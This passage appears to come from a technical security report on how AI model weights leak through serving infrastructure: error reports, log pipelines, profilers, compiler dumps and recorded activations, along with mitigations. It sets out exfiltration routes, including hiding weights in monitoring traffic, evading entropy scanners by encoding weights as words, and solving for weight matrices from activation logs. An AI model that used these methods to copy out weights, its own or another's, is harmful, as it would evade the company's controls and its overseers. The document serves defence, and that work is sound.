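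Weights appear in local variables less often than activations do. PyTorch normally keeps them inside layer objects, and a layer prints as a short description without values. The main exceptions are functions that load, convert or compress weights, because these handle the tensors directly. Errors during loading are therefore the most likely to expose weights, as with CPU crash dumps. Logged activations, covered in a later section, can also reveal something about the weights, but only indirectly.

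### What a printed tensor contains

PyTorch abbreviates any tensor with more than 1,000 elements and prints only the first and last three items in each dimension, according to PyTorch's *torch.set_printoptions*. A matrix of 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, a size found in open models with about 70 billion weights, has 234.9 million entries. PyTorch prints six values from each of six rows, or 36 in all, which is one in 6.5 million. The code in Debian's *_tensor_str.py* always picks the same positions, so an error that printed this matrix would reveal the same 36 values however often it recurred.

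A model with 80 layers and seven large matrices per layer has 560 such matrices. If every one appeared in an error report, with 36 corner values each, the reports would contain 20,160 values. Splitting each matrix across eight GPUs would raise the total to 161,280, because each slice has its own corners. That is about 0.0002 percent of the weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. Code that processes a matrix block by block could reveal more, since each block also has corners, but accidental errors would rarely affect enough blocks to matter.

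Several common changes remove this protection. The simplest is PyTorch's "full" print profile, which sets the threshold for abbreviation to infinity. The setting applies to the whole program, so an engineer who adds it to inspect one small tensor also changes what Sentry's client captures from all the others.

Printed in full, the example matrix would take up about 3 gigabytes of text, compared with 470 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. PyTorch would almost certainly use scientific notation, because some of the weights are close to zero, and its five significant digits are enough to restore every 16-bit value exactly. PyTorch formats the values one at a time, so the program would stall and someone would probably notice. A vector of 8,192 weights would take up at most about 100 kilobytes and attract no attention.

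Sentry has also removed its default limit on the length of each text in a report. Before version 2.34, its client cut each text after 1,024 characters, which is enough for about 80 printed weights. Version 2.34 raised the limit to 100,000 characters, and since version 2.61 the client cuts nothing by default. The size of the whole report is still limited. Debian's copy of the code gives a million bytes, or about 77,000 printed weights, as the largest report that the client can safely send, though a company with its own Sentry server can raise that. A company that updates the client may not realise that it had been relying on the old limit.

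Engineers who want more data can also raise the limits on items and levels. Sentry's *How to increase the amount of data shown in stack trace's variables* provides code for this, using 20 items and 15 levels as an example. Higher limits expose more tensors, but they don't expose more of each tensor.

Custom log lines are the most likely cause of a serious accidental leak. If an engineer converts a tensor to a Python list before logging it, Python prints every number, because it does not abbreviate lists. Writing the tensor's raw bytes as text has the same effect. An engineer might add such a line to find out why some weights arrived corrupted, and then forget to remove it. vLLM's *Troubleshooting* says to turn off debugging settings after use, but only because they slow the server down. One of them, which logs every function call, makes the model more than 100 times slower, so nobody will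 leave it on for long. A line that logs one tensor at each start causes no such slowdown and could remain for years.

vLLM's own failure log has a safer design. When the engine fails, a function prints each tensor's shape, device and number type but not its values, and a comment in the code gives protecting sensitive data as a reason. However, the function recognises tensors by their type, so if other code has already turned one into a list, it prints the whole list. Sentry's client lets a company hide values in a similar way, by defining how any type of object is printed. For programs that handle weights, turning off variable capture altogether is safer and takes only one setting.

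### Error messages that reach the customer

The inference API returns some error text to whoever sent the request, so a company could block every side output, such as logs and crash dumps, and still release that text.

In August 2025 NVIDIA fixed a chain of flaws in its Triton Inference Server, a popular open-source program for running AI models. The security company Wiz had reported the flaws in May and describes them in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. A very large request could cause an error in the part of Triton that runs Python models, and the error message returned to the sender included the name of a block of Triton's internal memory. Another feature lets customers name a block of memory for their inputs and outputs, but it did not check that the block was theirs. An outsider without an account could therefore give this feature the leaked name, then read and change some of Triton's internal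 memory. Wiz concluded that this could lead to a full takeover of the server and the theft of its models.

Wiz did not publish the details of the takeover. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, appeared two days after the fix and recorded no exploitation at that time. It rates the technical impact of the error-message flaw as partial, which is fair for that flaw alone. A thief can use the name of a memory block only if another part of the program gives access to anyone who knows the name, as happened here.

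vLLM had a similar flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a customer could send an invalid image and receive an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses to make attacks harder, and this message reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. Together with a flaw in an image decoder, it could let the attacker run code on the server. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

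Narrowing 4 billion guesses to eight takes 29 bits of information, less than two 16-bit weights contain. A limit on output volume cannot stop a leak that small. The remedy is to keep the detailed message in an internal log and give the customer only a fixed error code and a reference number, which an engineer can use to look up the message.

### Where a log line goes

Suppose a serving process rejects a request and writes a log line to its output. The container software saves the line in a file on the host. An agent, a small program on every server, reads the file, adds the server's name and sends the line to a collector. The collector gathers lines from many servers and passes them to a store, which indexes them so engineers can search them on a dashboard. Alerts copy some lines into chat messages and tickets. Many companies also forward logs to an outside vendor or use the vendor's service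 as their store.

The table describes a typical arrangement.

| Stop | What it keeps | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving process | The line in memory, briefly | Administrators, anyone who can attach a debugger |
| Local file and agent | Hours or days of one server's lines | Administrators, any program with the agent's rights |
| Collector | Minutes or hours of lines from many servers | The monitoring team |
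| Store | Weeks to years of lines, plus backups | Every employee with search rights, often most engineers |
| Dashboard and alerts | Excerpts in charts, chat messages and tickets | Engineers, support staff, managers |
| Outside vendor | Whatever the contract allows | Some of the vendor's staff and subcontractors |

Companies normally encrypt a log line as it moves between systems, but each system decrypts the line to process it. Removing a leaked line later means finding it in every system, including tickets and backups, and asking the monitoring vendor to do the same.

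Official advice on logging includes little about weights. *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, recommends that AI services be able to send logs to two or more remote destinations and requires a secure channel for all of them. A second destination helps investigators if an intruder wipes the first, but it is also one more store to protect. The document forbids services to log sensitive information, such as passwords, encryption keys and other credentials. These are only examples, so weights may also count as sensitive, but an engineer who works from the examples will look only for credentials.

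Sentry's reports skip most of this path because the client sends them directly from the serving process to the address in its settings, which may belong to the company's own Sentry server or to Sentry. According to Sentry, an address in the program's code takes precedence over one in an environment variable. A company can therefore fix the destination in signed code. If the code leaves the address blank, whoever controls the launch configuration decides where the captured variables go. CUDA's rule for GPU dumps is the reverse, with environment variables taking precedence over settings in code.

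### Monitoring traffic as a way out

An intruder who has reached a model server still has to get the weights out. A careful operator's firewall blocks nearly all outgoing connections from the server, but it usually allows monitoring traffic because the operator needs it to detect faults. This traffic is useful for hiding stolen weights because it flows constantly and its contents vary. It is also encrypted, so the firewall cannot inspect it.

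If a company uses an outside vendor, an intruder may be able to open an account with the same vendor and send the data there. A firewall that permits all the vendor's addresses would let the data through. Sentry's example addresses include the customer's organisation number in the host name, so a firewall rule can permit only the company's own account. Other vendors may use one host name for all customers. It is safer to let model servers send only to a relay inside the company, and to give only the relay the credentials for the vendor and a connection to the outside.

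Limits on log volume help too, but only if they cap the total for the whole fleet. If each eight-GPU server can send one megabyte of logs per second, a single server needs 11.6 days to send a terabyte of model weights. A fleet of 1,000 servers needs about 17 minutes, because every server holds the same weights and each has to send only a different thousandth. The fleet could send a 250-gigabyte 4-bit copy of the same model in about four minutes. Operators install the same serving software on every server, so an intruder who can slip a malicious change into it would control them all at once.

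The limit therefore has to apply to the whole fleet, at the relay or another point that all the traffic passes through. An alarm for unusual volume cannot replace it. The fleet in the example logs a gigabyte per second, so an intruder who adds 1 percent to that can send a terabyte in 28 hours, and normal traffic varies by much more than 1 percent over a day. The limit also has to cover a long period, because a patient intruder can stay below any hourly limit.

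Strict limits on outgoing data would change how companies keep logs. At SL4, RAND's suggested limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year would allow 50 gigabytes for a terabyte model, an average of 1.6 kilobytes per second, including the model's answers. Ordinary logs from 1,000 servers would not fit, so the detailed logs would have to stay inside and only summaries could leave. A hundred fleet-wide measurements of 8 bytes each, sent once a minute, add up to 420 megabytes a year. It also makes sense to count bytes after compression, because ordinary logs are repetitive and may shrink to a tenth of their size, while weights hardly shrink. The same limit would then restrict ordinary logging less than it restricts the theft of weights.

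### Checking logs for weights

Companies already scan their logs for secrets, mostly by matching known formats or names. Format scanners can miss even credentials, as Microsoft said its own did in the Storm-0558 case, and raw weights have no recognisable format to match. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, leaves dense data with no visible structure. Compression removes most of the remaining patterns, so the result looks like any other compressed file.

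Filters that match variable names are no more reliable. Sentry's optional filter for local variables replaces a value if the variable's name matches a term such as "password", "token" or "key". Programmers usually call the three main tensors in a language model's attention layers query, key and value. The filter is therefore likely to remove the key tensor, which is an activation, and leave the other two. It would also let through a variable called "weight". A company can add that term to the list, but the filter would still miss a weight tensor that a programmer had named "x".

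Because a company knows its own weights, it can compute fingerprints of many short stretches of them and compare all outgoing data with these. This should catch an accidental raw copy, but it fails if someone rounds, compresses or prints the numbers. The company also needs to protect the list of fingerprints.

Other checks look for properties common to large amounts of weight data. Size is the most useful property for catching accidental leaks. Log lines rarely need to be longer than a few kilobytes, so a collector can reject longer ones. It can also cap how much data each process sends per day. Either rule would stop a matrix printed in full.

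Entropy measures how unpredictable data is. If each character i makes up a share pᵢ of a text, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per character. Ordinary log text has about 4 to 5 bits. Binary data written as base64 text comes close to 6, and compressed or encrypted bytes come close to 8. A scanner can flag long high-entropy stretches, but it has to ignore short ones because request numbers and checksums look the same.

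Printed weights pass this check because they use only about 15 different characters, which keeps their entropy below 4 bits per character, lower than that of ordinary text. A collector needs a separate rule for long runs of numbers to catch them. A deliberate thief can also evade the check by encoding the weights as ordinary words. With a list of 1,024 words, each word carries 10 bits and takes about seven characters, including the space, so the data grows 5.6-fold. The fleet in the example would then need an hour and a half instead of 17 minutes.

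A schema check is stricter than either. The company specifies in advance which fields a log entry may contain and which values each may take, and the relay rejects everything else, including free text. Apple follows this principle on the servers that run AI models for its devices, as a later section explains. The check prevents a program that hasn't been compromised from logging a tensor by mistake. A compromised program can still hide data in the permitted values, but the company can calculate how much it could hide at most.

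Suppose each request produces one 5-byte entry, made up of an 8-bit event code, a 16-bit duration and a 16-bit token count. If 1,000 servers each handle 10 requests per second, a program that chose all three values freely could send 50 kilobytes per second, or a terabyte in 231 days. If the front end measures the duration and counts the tokens itself, the serving program controls only the event code, and sending a terabyte would take more than three years.

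A strict schema makes it harder for engineers to diagnose faults that nobody foresaw. Free-text messages are most useful for these faults, but under a schema an engineer must get a new field approved before the logs can help.

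## Profilers, tensor dumps and compiler debugging files

When engineers cannot tell from the logs why a server is slow or gives wrong answers, they use tools that record the computation. Some tools record metadata, such as the names, shapes, addresses and durations of operations, which describes the architecture but contains no weights. Others record the numbers inside the tensors, and one such file can hold every weight on a server. Serving software normally leaves these tools off, so they matter mainly during debugging or after an intruder has gained control of the configuration.

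### Timelines and memory maps

The PyTorch profiler records the name, start time and duration of each CPU and GPU operation in the part of the serving program that an engineer wraps with it. It can also record tensor shapes, memory allocations and source lines, but these options are off by default, according to PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020). With the shape option on, the profiler saves only the tensors' dimensions, though it keeps the tensors in memory slightly longer and may cause extra copies of them.

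A second PyTorch tool, the memory snapshot, helps engineers find out why a GPU has run out of memory. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) lists what the snapshot records for each block of GPU memory: the address, the size, whether a tensor is using the block, and the stack trace of the code that allocated it. The snapshot can also include a history of every allocation and release. No field holds the values stored in a block. PyTorch's website has a viewer for the file that runs in the browser and uploads nothing.

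PyTorch suggests that companies consider leaving the allocation history on in production, because recording an event takes only about two microseconds. But each event takes up several kilobytes, and the number of events is practically unlimited by default, so a long run can produce a file of several gigabytes. The length limit for log entries cannot apply to these files.

NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records a timeline of a whole program. The 2022 edition of NVIDIA's *Nsight Systems User Guide* lists summaries of CUDA calls, GPU functions, and GPU memory operations, with separate summaries of the memory operations by duration and by size. According to the guide, the profiler saves its recording in a file that engineers can export to other formats. If the recording covers model loading, the sizes of the copies to the GPU are nearly a list of the weight tensors' sizes.

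All this assumes that the serving program has not been compromised. PyTorch lets a program add any text to a profiler trace and attach its own notes to memory blocks in a snapshot. A compromised program could put weights in either place, and the file would still open as an ordinary trace. A gigabyte of base64 text holds 750 megabytes of data, so about 333 one-gigabyte traces could carry the 4-bit copy of a terabyte model.

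The schema check for logs can also protect traces. A converter inside the protected area would read each trace and write a new one containing only approved operation names, shapes and rounded durations. PyTorch saves memory snapshots in Python's pickle format, which can hold almost any Python object, and the ordinary loader may run code hidden in the file. The converter would therefore need a restricted reader for these snapshots.

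### What a trace reveals about the architecture

Suppose an outsider obtains a trace that includes tensor shapes from a server running the 80-layer model in the printed-tensor example. The trace shows the same seven matrix multiplications for every layer, so the outsider can calculate the model's size.

| Part of the model | Shape of each matrix | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 million |
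| Key and value matrices | 8,192 × 1,024 | 17 million |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 | 705 million |
| One layer in total | | 856 million |
| All 80 layers | | 68.5 billion |
| Input and output vocabulary | 128,256 × 8,192 | 2.1 billion |
| Whole model | | 70.6 billion |

Serving programs often merge some of these matrices or split them across GPUs, which makes the trace harder to read but does not change the total. GPU function names often show how many bits each number uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, the shapes can also show how many experts there are and how many process each word.

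Even without tensor shapes, the duration of a step gives an upper limit on the size of the weights a GPU used. The GPU must read each of those weights at least once to generate the next word. An NVIDIA H100 reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes per second, so a step that takes 10 milliseconds uses at most 33.5 gigabytes of weights on that GPU. The true figure is lower, because the GPU also spends time on other work.

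A rival developer could learn a lot from such a trace, but a thief who has the weight files would gain less, because the files already contain the tensors' names and shapes. A memory snapshot is more useful to a thief who has only a raw GPU crash dump from the same run, because it can partly replace the list of tensors in the host program's memory. Its stack traces also point to the code that created each block, and with another option, PyTorch adds the names of operations and the matching lines of the model's source code. A company should therefore store memory snapshots separately from GPU dumps and give different people access to each.

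PyTorch can also record an execution trace, a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another. Engineers use these traces to build benchmarks and simulators that repeat the same workload. A company could send a trace to a hardware vendor to get help with a slow server without giving the vendor the model, though the vendor would still receive a detailed description of the architecture.

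### Nsight Compute's backup of GPU memory

Nsight Compute, another NVIDIA profiler, examines individual GPU functions in much greater detail. It outputs measurements, but it may copy everything in the GPU's memory to obtain them.

The copying is necessary because a GPU can count only a few kinds of event at once. If an engineer asks for more, the profiler runs the function several times and collects some of the counts on each pass. Each pass must start with the same data, but the function may have overwritten some of it on the previous pass. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute CLI*, a function that merely adds two lists of numbers needs 46 passes.

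NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes the default solution, kernel replay (a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU). Before the first pass, the profiler saves a copy of all the GPU memory that the function can access. After that pass, it determines which parts the function changed, and it restores only those before each later pass. A function that generates text does not change the weights, so the profiler copies them but never restores them. The profiler makes no copy if one pass is enough.

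The profiler puts the backup in free GPU memory and uses host memory when that runs out, as it usually will on a model server. Suppose an 80-gigabyte GPU holds 60 gigabytes of weights and 15 gigabytes of other data, all of which the function can access. Only 5 gigabytes are free, so at least 70 gigabytes of the backup go to host memory. This again exposes the weights in host memory, where they had been only briefly during loading.

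A backup in host memory could reach disk, although NVIDIA doesn't mention disk in its description of this procedure. If the server has swap space (disk storage that the operating system uses when host memory is full), the system may move part of the backup there. A crash during profiling could also put part of it in a CPU crash dump, depending on how the profiler allocates the memory. An operator can turn off swap and disable crash dumps for the session.

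Another NVIDIA interface can write such backups to disk. It is part of CUPTI, a library for developers who build their own profilers, and it saves a program's GPU state so that the profiler can restore it later. According to NVIDIA's *CUpti_Checkpoint*, the interface stores this state in GPU memory first, then host memory, then the file system. Developers can set it to use no GPU or host memory, which leaves only the disk. NVIDIA plans a limit on disk use but has not implemented it. NVIDIA's description of kernel replay does not indicate that Nsight Compute uses this interface, but a company's own profiler might.

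Nsight Compute also offers application replay, which avoids the backup by running the whole program again for each pass. This is a poor fit for a large model because every run reloads the weights, so 46 passes would send them through host memory 46 times. The method also requires the program to behave identically on every run, which is difficult for a server that receives live requests. Engineers can avoid both problems by profiling with random weights, because the speed of most GPU functions depends far more on tensor shapes than on tensor values.

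Profiling with Nsight Compute normally requires a restart, because the engineer has to launch the server through the profiler. Release 2026.2.1 added support for programs that load the profiler's library themselves, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A company that wants to rule out profiling in production therefore has to check both how the program starts and which libraries it can load.

### Files that store tensor values

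Compilers and serving programs have debugging options that deliberately save tensor contents. PyTorch's compiler turns parts of a model into faster code. If it crashes or produces incorrect code, an engineer can have it write the failing part to a short script. In releases up to 2025, this option could also save the real inputs to files next to the script, which used random data if those files were missing.

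The compiler usually treats the weights, as well as the user's text, as "inputs" to the part it compiles, because this lets it use the same code with different weights. A script for one layer of the model above could come with 856 million weights, or 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If eight GPUs share each layer, a file from one of them holds an eighth of that.

In releases up to 2025, XLA, the compiler that Google's JAX software uses, had a similar option to store a snapshot of a compiled program with its arguments and results. JAX programs normally pass the weights as arguments, so if one compiled program covers the whole model, a snapshot can contain all the weights on that machine. The option that writes out only the intermediate code, by contrast, normally produces text about operations and shapes.

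In 2025, SGLang, an open-source serving program, had an option to save tensors to a folder while the model ran. It mainly recorded activations, the outputs of the model's layers. In the example model, each layer's output for one token is 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Its 80 layers produce 1.3 megabytes per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1.3 gigabytes. These files contain information about the customer's text, and someone with enough of them may be able to work out some of the weights.

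The table compares the tools. Its entries for the PyTorch compiler, XLA and SGLang describe releases up to 2025. Developers often change such options, so an operator should run the release it uses on a small model with random weights and check what appears on disk.

| Tool | Tensor values it saves | Where they or the results go | What turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch profiler | None | Screen, or a directory set in the code | Code in the serving program |
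| PyTorch memory snapshot | None | A file, by default in the program's working directory | Code in the serving program |
| Nsight Systems | Normally none | A recording file | An engineer running the profiler |
| Nsight Compute | A temporary backup of GPU memory, none in the results | Backup in GPU or host memory, results on screen or in a file | An engineer running the profiler |
| CUPTI checkpoint | The program's GPU memory | GPU memory, then host memory, then disk | Code in a custom profiler |
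| PyTorch compiler's failure script | Inputs to the failing part, including weights | A debugging directory | A setting at launch |
| XLA snapshot | Arguments and results, usually including weights | A dump directory | A compiler option |
| SGLang tensor dump | Outputs of layers | A folder named at launch | A launch option |

### Finding the first wrong layer

These options exist because some faults change the numbers without raising an error. The server keeps running, but its answers become slightly worse or turn into nonsense. Each layer uses the previous layer's output, so a mistake in layer 12 affects every layer after it, and the final answer doesn't reveal where the mistake began.

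To locate a fault, engineers run the same prompt through a reference version of the model, usually a slower program that they trust. They save the output of every layer from both runs and compare them in order. The first layer with a large difference contains the fault. They then compare the operations within that layer, which may mean looking at the weights.

Checksums, short codes computed from a tensor's bytes, cannot replace this comparison. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and round the result differently, so their activations differ in the last digits and their checksums don't match. Checksums do work for weights that should be identical, such as those in a file before and after copying.

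Two small examples show how much engineers can diagnose without seeing a tensor's contents. In the first, a loader swaps the rows and columns of a square matrix. The correct matrix has rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.25), and the input is (2, 4). The first output should be 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 4 = −3, and the second 2 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. With rows and columns swapped, the server computes 9 and −1. The shape is still two by two, so a record of shapes does not reveal the fault. A checksum of the loaded matrix reveals it if the company has a checksum of the correct matrix for comparison. A test with random weights also reveals it, because the loader would swap their rows and columns too.

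In the second example, a company stores weights in 4 bits to save memory. It divides them into blocks and represents each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a step size for the block. One block contains the weights 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and 7. The largest weight sets the step size to 1, so the first three round to zero. For the input (2, −1, 4, 0), the correct output is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, but the server computes 0.

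The shapes are correct, and the checksums match because every server has the same badly rounded copy. Testing with random weights would probably not reveal the fault either. If they all lay between −0.3 and 0.3, the step size would be about 0.04 and the rounding errors would be small. The fault comes from one unusually large weight, so engineers can find it only by examining the real weights or values calculated from them, such as the largest value in each block.

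| Fault | Shapes | Checksums | Random weights | Real values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matrix has the wrong dimensions | Found | Usually found | Found | Found |
| Copying damaged the weight file | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| A loader swapped rows and columns | Missed if the matrix is square | Found if computed after loading | Found | Found |
| A GPU function is wrong for one tensor size | Size found, error missed | Missed | Usually found | Found |
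| One large weight spoils the rounding of its block | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Found |
| A number becomes too large for its format on one prompt | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Found if engineers have the prompt |

Engineers can also trace some difficult faults without any tensor values. Kaichao You and colleagues found the cause of a rare hang in one of vLLM's attention functions by identifying the function that had stopped and its source code. The mistake came from an example in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of GPU code, and CUTLASS 4.3.0 fixed it. In a smaller demonstration, Kaichao You located the line of an endless loop using a GPU dump that left out the memory contents.

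If an investigation does need tensor contents, the comparison can run inside the protected area and report only the first wrong layer. For a model with 80 layers, there are 81 possible answers, including that no layer is wrong, so each answer reveals less than 7 bits. The company has to fix the reference model and the permitted difference in advance, because an engineer who could choose the reference values could recover the tensor by repeating the comparison with different guesses until they matched.

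Checksum tools should be similarly restricted, returning checksums only for whole tensors. A whole tensor's checksum reveals almost nothing about it to someone who does not already have a copy. But a tool that returns checksums for any range would fail RAND's "hard to abuse" requirement. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could request the checksum of one weight, try every value until one matched, and then recover the rest by extending the range one weight at a time.

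### Files that outlast the debugging session

Debugging tools create files that engineers did not request, and often remove them only if the session ends normally. Nsight Compute deletes its temporary results file unless the engineer names it. Since release 2026.1, it also leaves a log file after unrecoverable errors. CUPTI frees a checkpoint's disk space when the profiler calls a particular function, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Checkpoint API*. If the profiler crashes before that call, a copy of the GPU's memory may remain on the disk.

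Other files remain because nothing overwrites them. One of PyTorch's standard export functions names each trace after the server and the process number, so a restarted server normally writes new files beside the old ones. In You's example, NVIDIA's debugger unpacked compiled GPU code into a temporary directory. Nsight Compute results also include compiled code by default. Recent versions of its interface have an AI assistant whose chats engineers can save, so a company that deletes only the original results may keep excerpts from them in saved chats.

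Compiler caches are meant to outlast the session. Compiling a large model takes time, so operators keep the compiled code and often share it between servers. A compiler cache may ignore a new debugging setting and return code from an earlier compilation (You). Old code can also contain weights, because some compilers can treat weights as constants to make the program faster and may then include them in the compiled code. If an engineer later turns this option off, the cached file remains until someone clears the cache.

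For temporary files, the operator can destroy encryption keys as with crash dumps, but after each session instead of each week. Each session gets a disk area with its own key, and the operator blocks the tools from writing anywhere else. This would not work for a cache, which has to outlast the session. The operator can instead build the cache by compiling the model on a separate machine that has only the architecture and random weights, so the cache cannot contain the real weights. The model servers then get read-only access to it.

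## What recorded activations and statistics reveal about the weights

A log of activations contains no weights, but someone with enough logged activations can calculate them. If the log records both the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication, they can find the matrix by solving a system of linear equations. Whether this works depends on which tensors the log contains and how many tokens it covers.

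### Solving for a weight matrix

For example, a layer might have two inputs, one output and two unknown weights, w₁ and w₂. For one token, the log contains inputs of 2 and 1 and an output of 7, so 2w₁ + w₂ = 7. For another token, the inputs are 1 and 3 and the output is 11, so w₁ + 3w₂ = 11. The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. If the second token's inputs had been 4 and 2, its output would have been 14. The second equation would then have been the first one doubled, and the weights would have stayed unknown.

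For a full layer, let X be the matrix of recorded inputs, with one row per token, Y the matrix of recorded outputs and W the weights, so that Y = XW. Rows are independent if none is a combination of the others. If X has at least as many independent rows as the layer has inputs, the least-squares formula gives the weights:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. If X has as many rows as inputs, the formula reduces to W = X⁻¹Y. If X has more rows, the formula gives the W with the smallest total squared error across all of them.

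In the 80-layer example model, a feed-forward matrix with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs takes up 470 megabytes. To recover it, a thief needs its recorded inputs and outputs for at least 8,192 tokens, which nine prompts of 1,000 tokens would supply. The inputs take up 134 megabytes and the outputs 470 megabytes, so the log is 604 megabytes, about 29 percent larger than the matrix. A GPU can calculate the matrix from the log in less than a minute.

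The last feed-forward matrix in each layer has 28,672 inputs, so recovering it requires recorded activations from 28,672 tokens. A log with just enough data to recover every matrix in all 80 layers would take up about 301 gigabytes, compared with 137 gigabytes for the weights. A scanner that compares outgoing data with fingerprints of the weights would find no match in the log.

### Rounding, similar inputs and nonlinear steps

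In real logs, the recorded inputs are usually the exact numbers that the layer multiplied, but the GPU rounds the outputs. Solving for the weights magnifies these rounding errors when the inputs are similar. Suppose the true weights are again 2 and 3, and two tokens have inputs of (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The outputs are 5 and 5.03. If the GPU rounds both to one decimal place, the second output changes by only 0.6 percent, to 5.0, but the solution becomes 5 and 0 instead of 2 and 3.

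Extra tokens improve the weight estimates because their rounding errors partly cancel out. Quadrupling the number of tokens typically halves the error. The thief can then round each estimate to the nearest value that the storage format allows. If the company stores weights in 4 bits, each weight has only about 15 possible values, so rounding even a rough estimate may give the exact weight.

Even an unlimited log of activations cannot determine a whole weight matrix if the matrix's inputs vary in too few independent directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from tests on GPT-2 Small, an open model. Its final hidden state (hidden states are the activations that pass from layer to layer) has 768 numbers per token, but these varied in only 757 independent directions. A thief hardly needs the part of the next matrix that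 such a log leaves undetermined, because that part affects only inputs that the model practically never produces. In the first layer, the input often depends only on the token itself, so repeats of a token add no information and the thief needs a longer log.

If a nonlinear step comes between the multiplication and the recorded output, the thief can reverse it first, provided each recorded number corresponds to only one possible result of the multiplication. A ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes about half the equations, so the thief needs roughly twice as many tokens. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on TaylorMLP, a scheme for publishing values derived from a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The attack solved equations between the published values, which involve a nonlinear function,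 and recovered all but less than 1 percent of the weights, which were lost to numerical instability.

### What a shorter log still reveals

The protection engineers gain by recording less depends on what they leave out. Each output has its own column of weights, so a log with all the inputs but only 287 of the 28,672 outputs still discloses those 287 columns exactly, which is 1 percent of the matrix. Sampling tokens only delays the leak. A tool that records one token in a thousand collects 8,192 tokens after the server has processed 8.2 million, which takes 2.3 hours at 1,000 tokens per second.

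If the log stops at 4,096 tokens, the thief has half the equations needed for each output. These determine the matrix's output for any combination of the recorded inputs, though they don't determine half of the weights. Activations tend to cluster in a limited number of directions, so this may cover much of what the layer does in practice. But errors in one layer carry over into the next, and it is hard to say how well a model rebuilt from half the equations would work.

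Even a short log can be enough to recover low-precision weights. Suppose both weights in a layer with two inputs are whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the log contains one token with inputs of 100 and 1 and an output of 302. The only weights that fit are 3 and 2, even though one equation normally can't determine two unknowns. Carlini and colleagues discuss a related problem with low-precision weights that is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but they add that particular cases may still be easy. A company therefore can't assume a log is safe just because it contains fewer than 8,192 tokens.

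### Training an imitation

Many activation logs contain only the output of each whole layer. Each layer has seven matrices and several nonlinear steps, so least squares cannot recover the individual matrices. The thief can still train a substitute by starting from random weights and adjusting them until the substitute turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.

Unlike exact recovery, an imitation like this does not reproduce the original weights, and it may behave differently from the original model on inputs unlike those in the log. No number of tokens guarantees success. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the usual version, in which an attacker queries a deployed model and trains a surrogate on its answers. An activation log gives the thief much more to train on, because for each token it holds 8,192 numbers from every layer instead of a single word. The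 thief can also train the layers one at a time. Developers use the same technique legitimately. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), a small model learns to match a larger one's hidden states as well as its final scores, so it can draft text for the larger model to check.

Recorded activations can also replace training that requires a lot of computation. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose a way for strangers to run a model together without any of them obtaining all of it. Each participant holds a few layers. At regular intervals, neighbouring participants multiply their weights by a random matrix and its inverse. These cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but pieces collected at different times no longer fit together. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, repairing mismatched pieces by training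 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train the model from scratch.

An attacker can fit together two pieces of a scrambled model taken at different times if someone has recorded the activations between them for the same inputs at both times. The two recordings differ by a single matrix T, with X′ = XT, which least squares can find. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in their network, because the attacker would have to get identical inputs processed at both times. An AI company could use the same scrambling to stop a thief from combining GPU dumps from different servers. In a single-machine simulation, this reduced speed by about 3 percent and used about 10 percent more GPU memory. But engineers run the same prompt through two servers to find a faulty layer, and the resulting debugging logs could let a thief undo the scrambling.

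Masking the activations does not reliably protect the weights either. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked systems in which an untrusted GPU holds scrambled weights, while a trusted execution environment keeps the key and adds secret noise to the activations it sends out. Generating fresh noise for every request would be too slow, so these systems mix it from a small fixed set of noise vectors. An attacker who observes enough masked activations can work out which directions the noise occupies and use them to recover the key. This took about six minutes for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model. The attacker already had the scrambled weights, which someone with only a log would not have.

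### The theft of a final layer through an API

A log with outputs but no inputs still reveals something about the weights, though less than a log with both. In the best-known demonstration, in 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final matrix of two OpenAI models through the public API, without using any logs.

A model's final layer multiplies a hidden state of h numbers by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot vary freely. However many prompts an attacker sends, at most h of the resulting lists of scores are linearly independent. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of independent lists rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stayed there. A standard decomposition of the lists then gives the final matrix multiplied by an unknown h ×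 h matrix.

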